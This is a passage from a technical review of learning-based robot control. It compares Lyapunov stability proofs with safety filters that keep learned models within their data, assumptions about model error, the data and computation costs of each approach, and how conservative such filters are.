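| Worst case without out-of-distribution limit | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

In a second test, Seo and Bajcsy isolate the effect of the physics by replaying 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. The LUCID filter raises the number of demonstrations that avoid failure in all 20 settings from 10 to 77. It cuts the overall failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate barely changes, from 33% to 34%. With LUCID, more than half of the runs avoid failure without completing the task.

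On the real robot, the researchers collect 900 runs of the egg task and vary the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. They report that LUCID, used as a safety filter, reduces the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They also use it to choose among eight candidate action sequences from a pretrained robot policy, which raises the success rate from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20). In this second use, LUCID ranks short plans by their worst plausible outcome and is not meant to keep the robot in an invariant set.

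LUCID cannot predict outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. For example, if no recorded run shows an egg sticking to the spatula, the permitted perturbations are unlikely to produce that result.

### How much of the stability proof returns

Each of these methods relies on a function of the state, and sometimes of the input, with level sets that the system should be able to stay in, as in Lyapunov's method. For Lyapunov density models, the connection is exact. Kang and colleagues show that if G has a unique lowest point at an equilibrium and grows without bound far away, then minimizing G over the inputs and subtracting its lowest value gives a control Lyapunov function, which some input can always keep from rising.

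| Method | What the controller must keep in bounds | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Energy-like distance from a target | Convergence, if the function decreases on the real system |
| Lyapunov density model | Lowest data density on the future trajectory | Suitable inputs exist, with a bound that weakens as learning errors grow |
| In-distribution barrier function | Distance from the edge of the demonstrations | No guarantee for the learned function |
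| UNISafe | Worst future margin for failure and uncertainty | A limit on false alarms |
| LUCID | Worst future margin under plausible disturbances | No overestimate of safety, if the set contains the true dynamics and the solution is exact |

Guaranteeing avoidance still takes considerably less work than guaranteeing global stability. It needs no fixed target state, so a system can circle within a ring-shaped region of data or move between many goals. The function does not have to decrease strictly, because staying in the set is enough. The condition has to hold only in the region covered by data, where measurements can support it.

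In return, the engineer gives up the guarantee of convergence. The hopper that stands still and the robot arm that runs out of time both stay where the model is reliable. If a task requires the system to settle at a particular state, the engineer needs a separate argument that it will.

The saving is also smaller in practice than these definitions suggest, because none of the four papers on learned functions verifies its function over a whole region. Their experiments give good evidence that looking ahead prevents failures that checking only the current state would miss, but most of that evidence comes from simulation.

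Even a verified set would depend on how accurate the model is inside the data. In the scalar example, the controller could hold |x| ≤ 0.5 because the model was exact. If the model may be wrong by up to 0.05 at each step, the controller could hold only |x| ≤ 0.25. If it may be wrong by up to 0.1, no range remains, because the input can no longer offset both the error and the system's growth. The true error in the earlier example, 0.1x³, also reaches 0.1 at the edge of the data, but it is tiny near zero. A controller could therefore hold |x| ≤ 0.45, provided the engineer can establish how the error varies with the state.

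## What must be assumed about model error

Every guarantee about a learned model requires an assumption about the model's error at states and inputs that nobody has measured. A proof of global stability needs this assumption to hold at every state, while a method that stays near its data needs it only between the measurements and in a narrow band around them.

### Two systems that fit the same data

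Suppose an engineer has measured the scalar system without noise for all |x| ≤ 1 and found a model error of 0.1x³. These data fit both the cubic system, where the error is 0.1x³ everywhere, and the bounded system, where the error is 0.1x³ for |x| ≤ 1 and constant beyond that range, at 0.1 for positive x and −0.1 for negative x.

Under the controller u = −0.7x, the cubic system diverges from every initial state beyond √5, such as 2.5. Starting from 2.5, the bounded system instead moves to 1.35, 0.78 and 0.43. Its next state never exceeds 0.6|x| in magnitude, so V = x² decreases from every nonzero state and the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. Because the two systems behave identically for |x| ≤ 1, no amount of data from that interval can distinguish them.

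To claim global stability, the engineer might assume that the slope of the error never exceeds 0.5. Outside the data, the error is then at most 0.1 + 0.5(|x| − 1) = 0.5|x| − 0.4, which is below the controller's margin of 0.5|x|. The cubic system violates this assumption beyond |x| ≈ 1.29, even though the assumption looks cautious when the steepest slope in the data is 0.3. The engineer could therefore certify a loop that diverges.

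To certify only starting states up to 1.4, the engineer can assume much less, namely that the slope is at most 1.5 between 1 and 1.4. The steepest slope there is 0.59 in the cubic system and zero in the bounded one, so the assumption holds whichever system it is, and the engineer doesn't need to know which. With a planner that keeps the state within 1.2, the slope bound is needed only up to 1.2.

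Knowing the structure of the model error can replace assuming that the error is smooth. If the error is known from physics to be a multiple of x³, one exact measurement at x = 1 determines it everywhere. Adaptive control relies on this kind of knowledge. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on unknown terrain whose true height at position p is 0.01 cos(18p). A regression that uses the right periodic functions predicts the height reliably across a gap in the measurements, whereas a Gaussian process without that knowledge gives wider uncertainty intervals there. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, either method can give biased predictions and intervals that are too narrow.

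In their overview of the field, each family of methods that learns a model likewise depends on some prior structure, such as basis functions, a kernel or a network architecture. Model-free reinforcement learning needs the least prior knowledge, and they list no intrinsic guarantee for it.

### Estimating a Lipschitz constant from samples

The planner LMTD-RRT needs a number L that the slope of the error never exceeds in the trusted domain. The steepest slope in a finite sample usually underestimates the true maximum. Knuth and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples, to estimate how much higher the maximum lies:

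1. They draw a batch of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope between the two points of any pair.
2. They repeat this for many batches and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded slopes. This distribution has an upper limit, which serves as the estimate of L.
3. They run a goodness-of-fit test and reject the estimate if the distribution fits badly.
4. They add a margin, based on the standard error of the fit, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability.

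The estimated limit is 0.117 for the two-dimensional system, with a margin of only 0.0007, and 0.205 for the quadrotor, with a margin of 0.011. Such small margins show that the curve fits the sampled slopes closely, but the sample may still miss the steepest part of the error.

The theorem behind the method describes the distribution of the largest slope only as the number of pairs in a batch tends to infinity, so the stated probability is valid only in that limit, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. The goodness-of-fit test can reject a distribution that contradicts the data, but it can't prove that a distribution is right.

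A narrow irregularity is the hardest case. Suppose a joint sticks over a range of angles so small that a random sample falls inside it once in 10,000 draws. A set of 1,000 samples, the number used for the two-dimensional system, misses that range about nine times in ten. The estimate then reflects only the smooth part of the error, and the plan may pass through the angles where the joint sticks.

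The samples must also be independent draws from the domain. Consecutive states on a recorded trajectory are not independent, so an engineer must be able to start the system from many different states. Even a correct estimate of the constant applies only to the sampled domain, and Knuth and colleagues note that the constant can be larger outside it. The estimate is therefore enough for a plan that stays inside the domain, but not for a global claim.

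### Kernels, scaling constants and data density

Gaussian-process methods assume that the true error lies within β standard deviations of the prediction. Koller and colleagues concede that such a guarantee is "impossible for arbitrary functions". It becomes possible if the error belongs to the function space of the chosen kernel and its norm there is at most B. The scaling constant after n measurements is then

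β = B + 4λ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where λ describes the noise, δ is the allowed probability of failure and γₙ measures how much n measurements could reveal about the error. With λ = 0.1, γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 2.5 if B is 1 and 6.5 if B is 5. The engineer has to supply B, and finite data can't establish an upper limit on it.

This is a strong assumption because it also limits the size of the error at each state. Any function g with norm at most B satisfies |g(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x). For the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), k(x, x) is 1, so the error cannot exceed B at any state, however far from the data. With this kernel, neither of the two example systems meets the assumption on the whole real line. The cubic error grows without bound, and the bounded error has corners at x = ±1, whereas every function in this kernel's space is smooth. A polynomial kernel of degree three would admit the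 cubic error but not the bounded one.

Avoiding regions with little data has a different weakness, because data density measures how much data there is, not how well the model fits it. Suppose an engineer collects data evenly over |x| ≤ 3 and fits the linear model ax + u by least squares, which gives a = 1.74. At x = 3 the model is wrong by 1.08, although the data are as dense there as anywhere else, and more data collected the same way would not change that error. The engineer can detect it by comparing the model with its training data, as LMTD-RRT does when it discards badly fitted points.

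### Familiar states with new dynamics

That comparison is also useless if the system changes after training. Wear in a joint, a heavier load or wind can change the dynamics even at states with dense training data.

If the coefficient in the scalar system rises from 1.2 to 1.9, the model still predicts x⁺ = 0.5x under u = −0.7x, but the real loop is x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1x³, which diverges from every nonzero starting point. From x = 0.1, the state takes twelve steps to leave the range of the data. Until then, a density measure does not detect the change, because every state and input is close to the data, even though the prediction error is large from the first step.

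| Steps taken | State | Predicted next state | Real next state | Prediction error | Error at this state during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

An adaptive controller can use this error to correct itself. If it assumes a linear term with an unknown coefficient, the first noise-free transition gives an estimate of 1.901, and the controller can immediately choose a stronger input. Monitoring the prediction error requires no assumption about the form of the change. It shows that something is wrong but not how to respond, so the controller needs a safe fallback action.

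### Checking the model in flight

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combines a worst-case safety analysis with such a monitor. It represents the unknown part of the dynamics as a state-dependent disturbance d(x). A Gaussian process estimates d(x) from the difference between measured and predicted motion, and its 95% interval at each state serves as the error bound.

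They plan for the most harmful disturbance that the bound allows, as Seo and Bajcsy later did with LUCID. The safety value V(x) is again the worst future margin to the constraints, and the safe set contains all states where V is at least zero. A learning algorithm may choose any input while the state is inside this set, and a precomputed safe action takes over at the edge.

This guarantee requires a correct error bound, but Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. In continuous time, a trajectory cannot jump over a level set of V. If the bound is correct at every state on one level set between the system and the edge of the safe set, the safe action can keep the system from crossing it, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

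As new measurements update the Gaussian process, the monitor estimates the probability that the bound still holds by calculating how much of the new distribution lies inside the old interval. If the spread stays the same, the probability falls from 95% to 83% when the estimate moves by one standard deviation, and to 48% when it moves by two. When the probability falls below a threshold chosen by the designer, the system switches to the safe action, even in the interior of the safe set.

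Fisac and colleagues offer two versions of this check. The global version calculates the probability that some complete level set is still reliable, which is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time. Numerical methods can evaluate this bound at only about 25 points at once. The local version checks only the current state. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the safe action will keep V from falling at that state, but it does not ensure safety later.

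They tested the framework on real quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. In the first experiment, the monitor was off and the error bound was a fixed ±1.5 m/s². The learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell until the safe action applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. After about 60 seconds, the controller was roughly following its target height, and the quadrotor had never crashed.

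In the second experiment, the quadrotor recomputed its error bound and safe set during the flight. The first Gaussian-process model used only 10 seconds of data, and its overconfident intervals made the safe set too large. When the measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the predicted interval, the local check triggered the safe action several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A model based on 20 seconds of data produced a smaller safe set, and the local check did not intervene again.

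In the third experiment, the researchers changed the dynamics during the flight by switching on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor needed part of its thrust to resist the sideways wind, which acted as an unmodeled vertical force. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. The monitor allowed it to detect the mismatch and stay out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, although the quadrotor did not recompute its safe set in this test.

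The fan test is direct evidence that comparing predictions with observations can catch a change that the original bound did not allow for. But the test is small, with a safety model of only two states, height and vertical speed. Fisac and colleagues also use the local check, whose guarantee covers only the current state.

### Error bounds that learn from recent mistakes

Ordinary conformal prediction, which the UNISafe filter uses to set its uncertainty threshold, assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, drops this assumption by correcting the bound after each prediction. The designer chooses a target α for the share of errors that may exceed the bound. At step t, the bound is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the errors so far, and

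αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the bound. A success raises it by 0.01. Four successes therefore offset one miss, and in the long run about a fifth of the errors exceed the bound.

After T steps, the observed share of misses differs from α by at most

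(max{α, 1 − α} + η)/(Tη),

whatever the sequence of errors. With the values above, this is 17/T. After 100 steps, the share of misses lies between 3% and 37%, and after 1,000 steps between 18.3% and 21.7%. The proof requires no assumption about the dynamics, the noise or the data, but it also allows the bound to become infinite when αₜ falls to zero. Furthermore, it limits how many misses occur but not when they occur. All of them could fall in the seconds before a collision.

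*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies this method to safety filters for robots that plan with a learned world model. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, and an encoder infers the actual one from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter searches a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius set by adaptive conformal inference, for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the safe policy takes over. The filter therefore becomes more cautious when recent predictions have been poor.

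Cao and Bansal limit the radius, because a very large ball would include latent states with no physical meaning. They set the limit from a separate set of calibration runs, so their theorem again assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. For the simulated robot arm, by the theorem, the fraction of errors that exceed the bound is at most 30% plus the 17/T term, with 95% probability. For the real robot, the 30% becomes 45% and the probability falls to 75%. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery actions can make new runs differ from the calibration runs, which breaks the assumption, if the calibration runs contain no such actions. They also state that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

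The first test simulates a car entering a slippery region where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of the models in UNISafe's ensemble stay close to each other there even though all of them are wrong, and the car collides. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the learned safety value is consistent with its own training target, but it also fails to detect the change because both quantities come from the same faulty model. The observed prediction error rises as soon as the car enters the region, and the new filter steers the car away from the obstacle in time.

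Cao and Bansal test their filter in a simulated task where a robot arm must place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturb the world model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. Under these disturbances, their filter has the highest success rate. UNISafe has fewer failures but often stalls the robot, because the members of its ensemble disagree too often in this more complex task.

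In 480 runs, a real robot arm replays recorded movements to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the replays are undisturbed, all four filters rescue many throws that would have failed. When the arm jerks the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescue many. When the camera images arrive ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescues half as many throws as the new one.

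These results support measuring the error directly instead of inferring it from disagreement between models. However, the measurement depends on the encoder, which is also learned and uses the predicted state as one of its inputs. If the encoder and the world model make the same error on an image, the measured error can stay small even though the prediction is wrong.

### Can anyone check these assumptions?

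A finite set of measurements can disprove a claim about unmeasured states but cannot prove it. Researchers on each side have an answer to this objection.

Those who seek global proofs can reply that their assumption comes from physics, not data. The laws of mechanics determine how a robot's mass and link lengths enter its equations, even at speeds nobody has tested. Fisac and colleagues, who do not claim global stability, also argue that a designer always starts with some knowledge of the dynamics and should use it. The reply is convincing for rigid mechanisms but weaker for friction, contact and airflow, or when the real system has fast modes that the designer left out, as in Rohrs's counterexample.

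Knuth and colleagues reply that robust control needs an accurate prior model to bound the error tightly, while their planner avoids that need by staying where data exist. Their claim also covers a limited domain, so engineers can test it by random sampling, which they could not do over an unbounded state space. If 300 new random samples from the trusted domain all satisfy the error bound, an engineer can be 95% confident that the bound fails on no more than about 1% of the domain. However, the error could still be large in that 1%, and a planner that optimizes its route may favor those states. The test result also becomes outdated when the dynamics change.

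Researchers who monitor model error can argue that they don't have to trust an assumption about it for long, because the system keeps checking that assumption against new observations. Monitoring keeps the system safe only if the first wrong predictions do no serious damage and the safe action still works under the changed dynamics. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor met both conditions. The wind was strongest near the floor, and the vehicle still had enough thrust to climb away.

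## What each approach costs in data, computation and performance

For some linear systems, the amount of data needed to find a stabilizing controller grows exponentially with the number of states. No learning method avoids this requirement, which can also apply to a controller that only has to stay near its data. The approaches differ more in how much computation their proofs need and how much performance they give up.

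### Linear systems that are hard to stabilize

Tsiamis and colleagues study how many steps of data, N, a learner needs to stabilize a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Hw, where w is random noise. The learner chooses the inputs for those N steps, within a limit on their average energy, and then must pick a fixed gain K for which u = Kx stabilizes the system.

Take a system with two states,

x₁⁺ = x₁ + αx₂ + w₁, x₂⁺ = u + w₂.

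The input reaches x₁ only through x₂, so the learner must know the sign of the coupling α. If it gets the sign wrong, every correction pushes x₁ farther away. If α can be arbitrarily close to zero, noise can hide its effect, and no fixed number of samples is always enough. Tsiamis and colleagues therefore assume that every coupling between states has a minimum strength μ.

This makes the number of samples finite, but it can still be enormous if the input has to pass through a chain of states:

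x₁⁺ = x₁ ± μx₂ + w, x₂⁺ = μx₃, …, xₙ⁺ = μu.

If μ is below 1, each link weakens the signal, and an input reaches x₁ multiplied by μⁿ. With μ = 0.5 and ten states, about a thousandth of the input is left. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a learner needs on the order of a million measurements to detect the signal.

For systems with n states, one input and couplings of at least μ, any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on all of them needs

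N ≥ (1 − μ)² ln(1/(3δ)) / (2σ²μ²ⁿ),

where σ² is the limit on the average squared input. With μ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, this is about 240 samples for five states, 250,000 for ten and 250 million for fifteen. Inputs ten times as large reduce the number by a factor of 100, but they also push the system farther from its target, where a linear model may no longer hold.

A controller that avoids unreliable regions also has to know the sign to keep x₁ in the chain near the data. Without control, x₁ follows a random walk and is typically about 10 away from its start after 100 steps.

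### When stabilization is cheap

The number of samples needed depends on the controllability index κ, the number of steps the inputs need to steer a linear system to any state. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the number of samples is at most exponential in κ. If κ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

Many machines have a small κ. In Ho and Doyle's class of systems, every state has its own input, so κ is 1. In a robot arm with a motor at each joint, torques change the speeds in one step and the positions in two, so κ is 2 for the linearized arm, regardless of the number of joints. A cart that balances a pole has four states and one motor, so κ is 4.

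The lower bound applies only when μ is below 1, and its hard examples have noise only in the first state. Noise in the other states would move them and reveal how they are coupled.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, show that learning to stabilize a system can be hard even when noise affects every state. In their examples, the coefficients are easy to estimate, but stabilizing the system requires extremely accurate estimates.

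In a one-state example, a gain K stabilizes x⁺ = 3x + u if it lies between −4 and −2, and x⁺ = 3x + 2u if it lies between −2 and −1. No gain stabilizes both, so the learner has to find out which system it is controlling. That is easy here because the input coefficients are 1 and 2.

With more states, two systems can be almost identical and still have no stabilizing gain in common. Zeng and colleagues use a chain in which the first state grows by a factor r at each step and every link has strength v. The input also acts directly on the first state, with a coefficient of 0 in one system and m in the other. A single gain can stabilize both only if

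m < (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ.

For r = 3 and v = 0.5, the limit is about 0.03 with five states and 0.001 with ten. A learner therefore has to detect a difference that halves with every added state. Since the error of an estimate from N samples falls as 1/√N, each added state requires four times as many samples.

In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, only one coefficient is unknown, and the learner estimates it by least squares and treats the estimate as exact. They record how long a run must be for at least 90% of 200 trials to produce a stabilizing controller. This length also grows exponentially with the number of states.

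Both papers describe worst cases for a learner that must commit to a fixed linear gain, so their theorems do not cover an adaptive controller that keeps changing its gain.

When the form of the equations is known, a few measurements can be enough. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions. If the measurements are exact and sufficiently varied, the learner needs only as many measurements as there are functions. For the scalar system 1.2x + 0.1x³ + u, with x, x³ and u as the candidate functions, three measurements determine the dynamics at every state.

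### Copying an expert from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy an expert's actions. It needs no model of the dynamics, and the demonstrations come from the states where the system should stay. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the learned controller can drift away from the expert's trajectory exponentially fast, even in a stable system.

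The analysis covers systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both without control and under the expert. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, but not the dynamics. It returns a smooth policy that is either deterministic or adds noise that does not depend on the state.

In the problems they construct, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small ε, up to a constant factor. For every learner of this kind, however, there is a problem in which the error during execution is at least proportional to

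min{1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M bound the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. The second term caps the growth.

The proof uses pairs of systems in which each expert's policy would destabilize the other's system. For example, one system could be x⁺ = 0.5x + u with the expert u = −x, and the other x⁺ = 0.5x − u with the expert u = x. Each expert turns its own system into x⁺ = −0.5x, which is stable, but would turn the other into x⁺ = 1.5x, which is unstable. One demonstration is enough to identify the expert in this example, but Simchowitz and colleagues build larger pairs in which the demonstrations do not contain enough information to do so. Applying no input would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert.

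They simulate one such system. A standard neural network that copies the expert's actions accumulates large errors. A diffusion policy does better, and it improves further when it predicts four or eight actions at once and executes them without feedback, because its errors then have fewer chances to affect its next decision. Zero or random input gives larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy, because the system is stable without control.

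The result does not apply if the learner knows the dynamics, because it can then restrict itself to policies that stabilize the system. Simple imitation also works if the expert stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable without control, no method that uses only concentrated demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

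Data that lie exactly on a good path contain no information about how to return to it, which matters for avoiding unreliable regions. Knuth and colleagues added random variations to their expert's movements, and these provide some of that information.

### Checking a Lyapunov condition

Even with enough data, an engineer who wants a certificate has to check that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout the region. Checking this on a grid quickly becomes impractical. Suppose each state variable ranges from −2 to 2 and grid points are 0.02 apart, as in the earlier example with τ = 0.01.

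| Number of states | Grid points | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 40,000 | Less than a millisecond |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 seconds |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 18 hours |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 130 billion years |

A quadrotor that moves in three dimensions has twelve state variables.

Branch-and-bound verifiers need far fewer checks because they use small boxes only where the condition is nearly violated. In the scalar example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x³ lowers V = x² by 0.89 at x = 1.25. Between 0.5 and 2, this decrease changes by at most 2.12 per unit of x, so it is at least 0.36 everywhere from 1 to 1.5. One evaluation thus covers an interval containing 25 grid points. If the bound were negative, the verifier would split the interval and check each half.

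*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) makes this method faster by using curvature as well as slope. V and the controller are neural networks with a preset Lipschitz constant, so the second and third derivatives of V can be bounded. The verifier calculates three lower bounds for each box and uses the highest. Halving the width of a box reduces the uncertain part of the bound to a half if the bound uses only the slope limit, to a quarter if it also uses the gradient at the centre, and to an eighth if it adds the second derivatives there.

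The verifier also processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. dReal, the solver that Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use, runs only on ordinary processors and uses no derivative information. Wei and colleagues report that their method cuts verification time significantly. They test it on six simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Such a quadrotor usually has six state variables, half as many as one that moves in three dimensions.

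In the worst case, the number of boxes a verifier must check still grows exponentially with the number of states. A verifier that uses only a slope limit of 1 and requires an accuracy of 0.1 on a cube with sides of length 2 may need roughly 800 boxes with two states, 2.6 million with four and 14 billion with six. Curvature bounds allow larger boxes but don't remove the exponential growth.

Faster verification does not make the model more reliable. Wei and colleagues let the true dynamics differ from the model by up to a known bound ε(x), and require the Lyapunov function V to decrease for every such difference outside a small ball around the target. They state that the certificate is only as strong as this bound, and treat finding the bound as a separate problem.

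### Why global verification has no general algorithm

Splitting a region into boxes works only if the region is bounded. Some solvers can check an unbounded space directly for polynomial systems. Hu and colleagues point out that global verification becomes undecidable once the equations contain terms such as sines, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in finite time for every system.

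In the classical argument, an equation with sines can force its variables to be whole numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Hu and colleagues make the same claim for tanh, a common activation function in neural networks. The classical argument does not cover tanh, which is zero at only one point, but it does cover the sines in most robots' equations of motion.

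Undecidability rules out a procedure that works for every system, but a particular system can still have a stability proof. For example, the energy argument for the pendulum with friction holds at every angle and speed, even though the equation of motion contains a sine.

Automatic tools can also avoid the problem by restricting the domain. Hu and colleagues use an interval-based solver to check their learned controllers on a bounded box, and they analyse a small ball around the target separately. In their setting, the designer knows the form of the learned equations, so the equations hold at every state. The certificate is limited to a bounded region because the verification covers only that region.

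### The cost of checking distance to the data

Checking whether a planned state is close to the training data takes much less computation. A computer can compare the state with every training point, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of points and the number of variables. For Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor, with nine million points and twelve state and input variables, this takes about 108 million coordinate comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. If a neural network estimates the data density instead, each check takes one pass through the network, regardless of the size of the data set.

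Checks for unreliable regions are part of planning or control, so the computer has to repeat them for every candidate step. An engineer verifies a Lyapunov function once, before the system runs, and doesn't have to repeat the proof as long as the model stays valid.

The less demanding approach also gives a weaker result. Showing that the system can stay near its data requires a function such as a Lyapunov density model, and calculating that function exactly on a grid again takes a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Kang and colleagues and Seo and colleagues avoid the grid by training neural networks, but they then have no proof that the system will stay near its data. Fisac and colleagues keep the exact calculation, but for a safety model with only two state variables.

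Avoiding unreliable regions saves data and computation only when the task requires a small part of the state space, because covering a whole region with data also takes exponentially many points.

### A target outside the trusted domain

Suppose the target in the scalar example is x = 3. With data from |x| ≤ 1, the planner of Knuth and colleagues can use states only up to about 1.07, even with the best choice of radius, so it finds no plan, although the system can reach the target easily.

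An engineer who knows that the dynamics have a linear and a cubic term can learn both coefficients from the same data and use

u = 1.5 − 0.7x − 0.1x³.

The closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.5x + 1.5. From x = 0, the state goes to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, and it converges to 3 from every starting state.

The same controller fails badly if the true nonlinear term is 0.1x⁵. Over the range of the data, the two terms never differ by more than about 0.02, so noisy measurements might not distinguish them. The system starts well, moving from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.67, but it jumps to about 14.5 at the next step and then diverges. A controller that avoids unreliable regions would not have attempted the task in either case, which would have prevented this failure but also ruled out the earlier success.

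### How many safe actions a filter refuses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often filters block actions that would have been safe. Its filters predict collisions from camera images, but like filters that detect unfamiliar states, they rely on a learned, compressed description of the scene.

In the simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block is placed at random, and the filter can detect it only in the camera images. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

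The researchers compare three designs. In the first, a classifier uses the latent state of the planner's world model, which is trained without safety labels. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the filter its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels.

Conformal calibration sets each filter's threshold so that the filter accepts an unsafe action with at most 2% probability. The filters are therefore about equally strict towards unsafe actions and differ in how many safe ones they refuse. The table also includes a reference filter that receives the block's exact position from the simulator.

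| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs stopped short | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Exact state | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| Planner's latent state | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The refusal rates come from recorded random actions. The shares of runs that reached the goal or stopped short are based on the 109 runs in which the block did not cut off the goal, while the collision rates are based on all 150 runs. In the planning test, the separate encoder uses a slightly different classifier, which refuses 19% of safe actions.

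Two of the filters prevent most collisions largely by stopping the ball. With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reaches as many goals as it does without a filter, and collisions fall from 48% to 7%. In tests on random actions, the exact-state filter blocks safe actions more often than the separate-encoder filter, yet the planner reaches slightly more goals with it. The blocking rate in those tests is therefore only a rough guide to how well a filter works during a task.

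Mootz and colleagues attribute the difference to information missing from the latent state. They divide each latent space into cells of similar states and actions. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell must reject all ten to block the unsafe one. The share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that this kind of filter can reject while blocking every unsafe action in the data. The overlap is 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The trained classifiers reject fewer actions because they can make different decisions within a cell.

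To test whether each latent state represents the block, the experiment uses 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state makes the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it is always wrong about one of them. With the separate encoder, the filter is right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. A world model trained to predict what happens next may therefore discard the detail that determines whether an action is safe.

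Stricter calibration makes all the filters more conservative. At a miss rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, the three designs refuse 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. At 20%, each refuses only about 4%. For a miss rate δ, calibration also needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples of unsafe actions, which is 49 for 2% and 499 for 0.2%. These may be hard to collect on a real robot.

These figures come from one simulated maze and one world model. The calibration applies to random actions, and a planner may choose actions on which the filter performs worse. But the pattern agrees with the results for UNISafe and LUCID, which also prevented some failures by leaving tasks unfinished.

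### High gains

A controller that must tolerate a large model error often needs stronger feedback. In the scalar example, different linear controllers give different regions of attraction on the real system.

| Controller | Real system converges from \|x\| below | Input at x = 1 | Sum of squared states in the linear model from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x | 2.24 | 0.7 | 1.33 |
| u = −1.2x | 3.16 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
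| u = −2.1x | 4.36 | 2.1 | 5.26 |

Raising the gain from 0.7 to 1.2 enlarges the region and reduces the deviation from the target. A gain of 2.1 enlarges the region further, but near the target the state changes sign and shrinks by only 10% at each step. No linear controller extends the region beyond √20 (about 4.47), so a higher gain alone cannot make the result global.

*Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (Colombo, Beckers and Giribet, 2026) studies this trade-off for quadrotors. Drag, wind and the airflow near the ground produce forces that the standard equations leave out. An engineer can compensate with higher controller gains, but the quadrotor then reacts sharply to small deviations, uses more energy and may need more thrust than its motors can deliver. High gains may also excite fast dynamics that the model omits, as in Rohrs's counterexample.

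Vertical motion near hover shows how the gain depends on the model error. If x is the deviation from the desired height, the controlled quadrotor follows

ẍ = −h₁x − h₂ẋ + d,

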